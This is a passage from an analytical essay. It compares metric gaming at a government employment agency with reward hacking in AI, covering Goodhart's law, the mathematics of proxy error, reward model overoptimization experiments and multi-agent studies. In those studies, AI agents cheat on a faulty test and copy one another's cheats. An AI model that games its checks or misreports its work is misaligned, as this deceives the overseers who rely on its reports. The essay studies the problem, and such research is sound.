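Courty and Marschke describe the programme's history as a loop in which the department set a measure, local managers learned to game it, the department found out and changed the measure, and the managers looked for new ways round it. They think this is hard to avoid because the people who run a programme every day know more about how to move its figures than the people who design the measures. Blau had expected a similar pattern in organisations generally, with each solution creating the next problem. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that some governments went back to paying private providers a fixed amount, or took the work back into their own offices, after distortions in performance-based contracts.

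## What the case shows about AI systems trained on proxies

### How the case reaches AI research

AI researchers worry about proxies for much the same reasons as Ridgway and Campbell did, but they don't seem to have got the worry from Blau. A limited search found no AI papers, books or posts that name him. The nearest link is Campbell's paper, which cites the agency in support of his law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law from that paper. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) cites the paper and work on the economics of incentive contracts, but not Blau, Ridgway or Austin. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023), which questions the measures developers use to judge AI systems, cites Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern. Readers who followed these citations back to Campbell would find the agency, but that doesn't show that the case influenced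 how AI researchers think.

Developers want a language model to give helpful and accurate answers, but people have to check answers carefully to judge these qualities. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that the company therefore trains a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has learned from a limited number of human judgements, so it also gives some bad answers high scores. The harder developers push the score up, the more likely they are to end up with those answers. Getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to track is called reward hacking.

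The agency illustrates well how a score can differ from a goal. It is weaker evidence about the effects of pressure to improve the score, because Blau's article *Formal Organization* does not report whether matches got worse where supervisors relied more on the figures.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, and so keeps the options whose *M* is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising *M* destroys its statistical relationship with *G*. They distinguish four mechanisms. The agency examples in the table are invented.

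| Mechanism | How the relationship fails | Example at an employment agency |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | *M* is *G* plus noise, so choosing the highest *M* also selects for lucky noise | The month's top interviewer happened to get the easiest openings |
| Extremal | Very high values of *M* lie outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship | More interviews mean more matches up to fifteen a day, but not at thirty-six |
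| Causal | The regulator changes *M* in a way that does not carry through to *G* | Managers book twice as many applicants into the same hours |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals manipulates *M* or exploits the regulator's reliance on it | An interviewer hurries applicants out to raise the count |

The short interviews are mainly an example of the adversarial mechanism. They fit a subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The regulator gives someone a reason to raise the metric, and that person raises it by changing something the regulator had overlooked because it had never varied much. At the agency, this was the length of an interview. Before anyone counted interviews, the number an interviewer held probably depended mostly on how many applicants came in. The extremal mechanism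 also played a part if some interviews became too short to be useful.

The case fits less well with the model that Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell's law. In that model, people pursue their own goal by influencing which options score well, so that the regulator's choice ends up serving them. Blau's interviewers had no such separate scheme. They wanted good figures because their managers cared about the figures.

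Hoarding openings is also adversarial, but that label explains little because the taxonomy's simple models have only one regulator and one other agent. The harm at the agency came from several interviewers competing for the same credit. Even if every placement had been an excellent match, an interviewer could have gained by holding back an opening that a colleague would have filled sooner. Blau's comparison of whole groups explains the hoarding better than a comparison of *M* with *G* for each person.

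The timing also differs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, the regressional mechanism tends to appear first, followed by the causal, the extremal and finally the adversarial. They expect the adversarial mechanism even where nobody set out to cheat, because a powerful enough search through strategies will find some that manipulate the proxy. At the agency, a supervisor's tally was enough to produce it without a powerful search, because the interviewers already had interests of their own and understood how the count worked.

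### Why rare, large errors matter

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the simplest version of the problem, in which the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus an error *ξ*. If the error is independent of the goal, the correlation between *M* and *G* is 1/√(1 + *ε*²), where *ε*² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. When *ε* is small, the correlation is close to 1 and the measure looks excellent. Whether it still works among the highest scores depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

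Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals true quality except in one case in a thousand, when a mistake adds 10 points. The correlation between score and true quality is about 0.95. About 96 per cent of cases that score above 2 have a true quality above 2. Nearly all cases that score above 5 are mistakes, and their average quality is about that of a case picked at random. Someone who raised the cut-off from 2 to 5 to get better results would lose almost all the gain from selecting by score.

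Normally distributed errors do much less damage because huge errors are extremely rare. The correlation among the top scorers still shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 stays useful until someone selects more strictly than about one case in 50 billion. With thick-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14 per cent for the same measure, or about the top half for one with a correlation of 0.9. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top scores, so pushing the score higher makes the result worse.

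The agency's placement count worked better than its interview count, perhaps partly because every placement required an employer to hire someone. That requirement limited how far the count could diverge from useful work.

The assumption of independence does not fit the agency, though. Spending an hour interviewing instead of telephoning employers raised the count and could lower the value of the work, so the error was probably largest when the work was worst. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption and work through two cases.

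In the first, the goal and the error are both normally distributed, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, and the goal varies more than the error. Among scores above a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is about *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the expected goal is 0.80*m* when goal and error are independent, 0.73*m* when *c* = 0.2 and 0.94*m* when *c* = −0.2. It rises with the threshold in all three cases, even though the goal's correlation with the measure weakens among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign.

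Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case has a thick-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is low. As the threshold *m* rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, roughly in proportion to 1/*m*^(*k*−1), where a larger *k* means a thinner tail. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the expected goal about a hundredfold if *k* = 3 and a thousandfold if *k* = 4. The fall is therefore steeper when the tail is thinner, the reverse of what one might expect from the independent case. They built this example to show what can happen, so it doesn't show how often it happens. But it does mean that we need to know whether a measure goes badly wrong on the worst work, as well as how often it goes badly wrong.

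### Experiments with reward models

The standard experiment on this question comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed a true score to compare with the proxy, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Then they optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

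The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far the answers had moved from the original model's. With best-of-*n* selection, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one, the gain in the gold score was close to *d*(*α* − *βd*). This gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. They chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted to all the results afterwards.

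Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, as expected. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. This is a reason not to assume that more capable systems are better at gaming a score, though two sizes of an old model can't settle the question. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise could not have made the gold score fall. Either the errors had a different distribution or another of the four mechanisms caused the fall.

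Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to find out how much additional data helps. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns fall steeply. Both experiments used a model's score as the true goal, so they show how one proxy diverges from another but don't measure whether people were worse off.

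In some cases the true score hardly moves. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training. It averaged 1.02 over the second half of training, while the true reward averaged 0.03. Of these results, this one looks most like the interview count in Blau's study.

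Developers can respond by collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, this slows the problem but helps less each time. The Department of Labor had a similar experience when it revised its job-training measures, although there local managers deliberately looked for ways round each new version.

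### Agents that can see one another's work

A more recent set of experiments is closer to Blau's study because it concerns groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that work through a task using tools. Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

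Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid added a sentence explaining that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without the sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 did. Rejecting cheats did not always deter other agents. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that they could also see in the record how to do it.

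The results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The effect was also weaker in some conditions. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes, 39 per cent cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if it had not.

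Vaid does not mention Blau, but Vaid's experiments, like Blau's comparison of groups, found something that a study of individuals alone would have missed, since most of the agents followed the rule until they saw someone else break it. Vaid could change one line of the record and keep the rest the same, whereas Blau could only compare two existing groups. The causes of the harm were also quite different, since Blau's interviewers withheld information and Vaid's agents copied it.

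Vaid's agents responded to what they read about how the system would judge their work, and in this respect they resemble Blau's interviewers more than Gao and colleagues' language models do. The agents did not learn to cheat from a reward during the experiments, because their models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed fixed.

### How far the analogy goes

Manheim treats offices and machines as examples of one problem and writes that poorly designed metrics will be exploited in both. The strongest reason to doubt that we can learn much about machines from Blau's study is that his interviewers understood what the agency was for. An interviewer who rushed applicants could still recognise a good match, and might well have gone back to making more of them if the managers had stopped counting. Training on a score changes the system itself, so if developers stop using a bad reward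 model, the habits it produced remain until further training removes them. Vaid cites several studies in which reward hacking learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones.

The interviewers also had professional norms and could adapt together, as they did when they developed practices to deal with competition. A model trained on a score has only whatever restraint its training gave it, so the case may understate the problem for AI in this respect.

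Developers have some controls that the agency's managers lacked. They can stop training when a more trustworthy check starts to show worse results, return to an earlier version of the model, or avoid choosing the option with the highest score. Demski and Garrabrant describe a method called quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a set of options that are safe on average. If the average error across the set is at most *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. With *c* = 0.01, that limit is 0.1 for the top tenth and 1 for the top hundredth. The method depends on having a trustworthy set of options, which may be the hardest part. A manager could do something similar by setting a modest target and giving no credit beyond it, but the interviewers would still know that someone was counting.

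A defender of the analogy can reply that the argument doesn't depend on human motives and requires only an imperfect proxy and enough pressure to optimize it. Best-of-*n* selection supports this reply well, since it leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the answer with the highest proxy score. The procedure involves no desire for a good rating or fear of a supervisor, but the gold score still eventually falls as *n* increases.

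The reply succeeds, but it makes Blau's study less important to the argument. If motives don't matter, the reward model experiments are much better evidence than a study of one office where motives were always present. Blau's study is more useful for thinking about AI agents that know how they will be judged and work alongside others. But its most distinctive finding, hoarding, remains untested in such agents. Vaid's software automatically posted each agent's code to the shared record, so no agent could withhold anything. To test for hoarding, a researcher would have to score agents separately and let each one decide whether to share something a teammate could use better.
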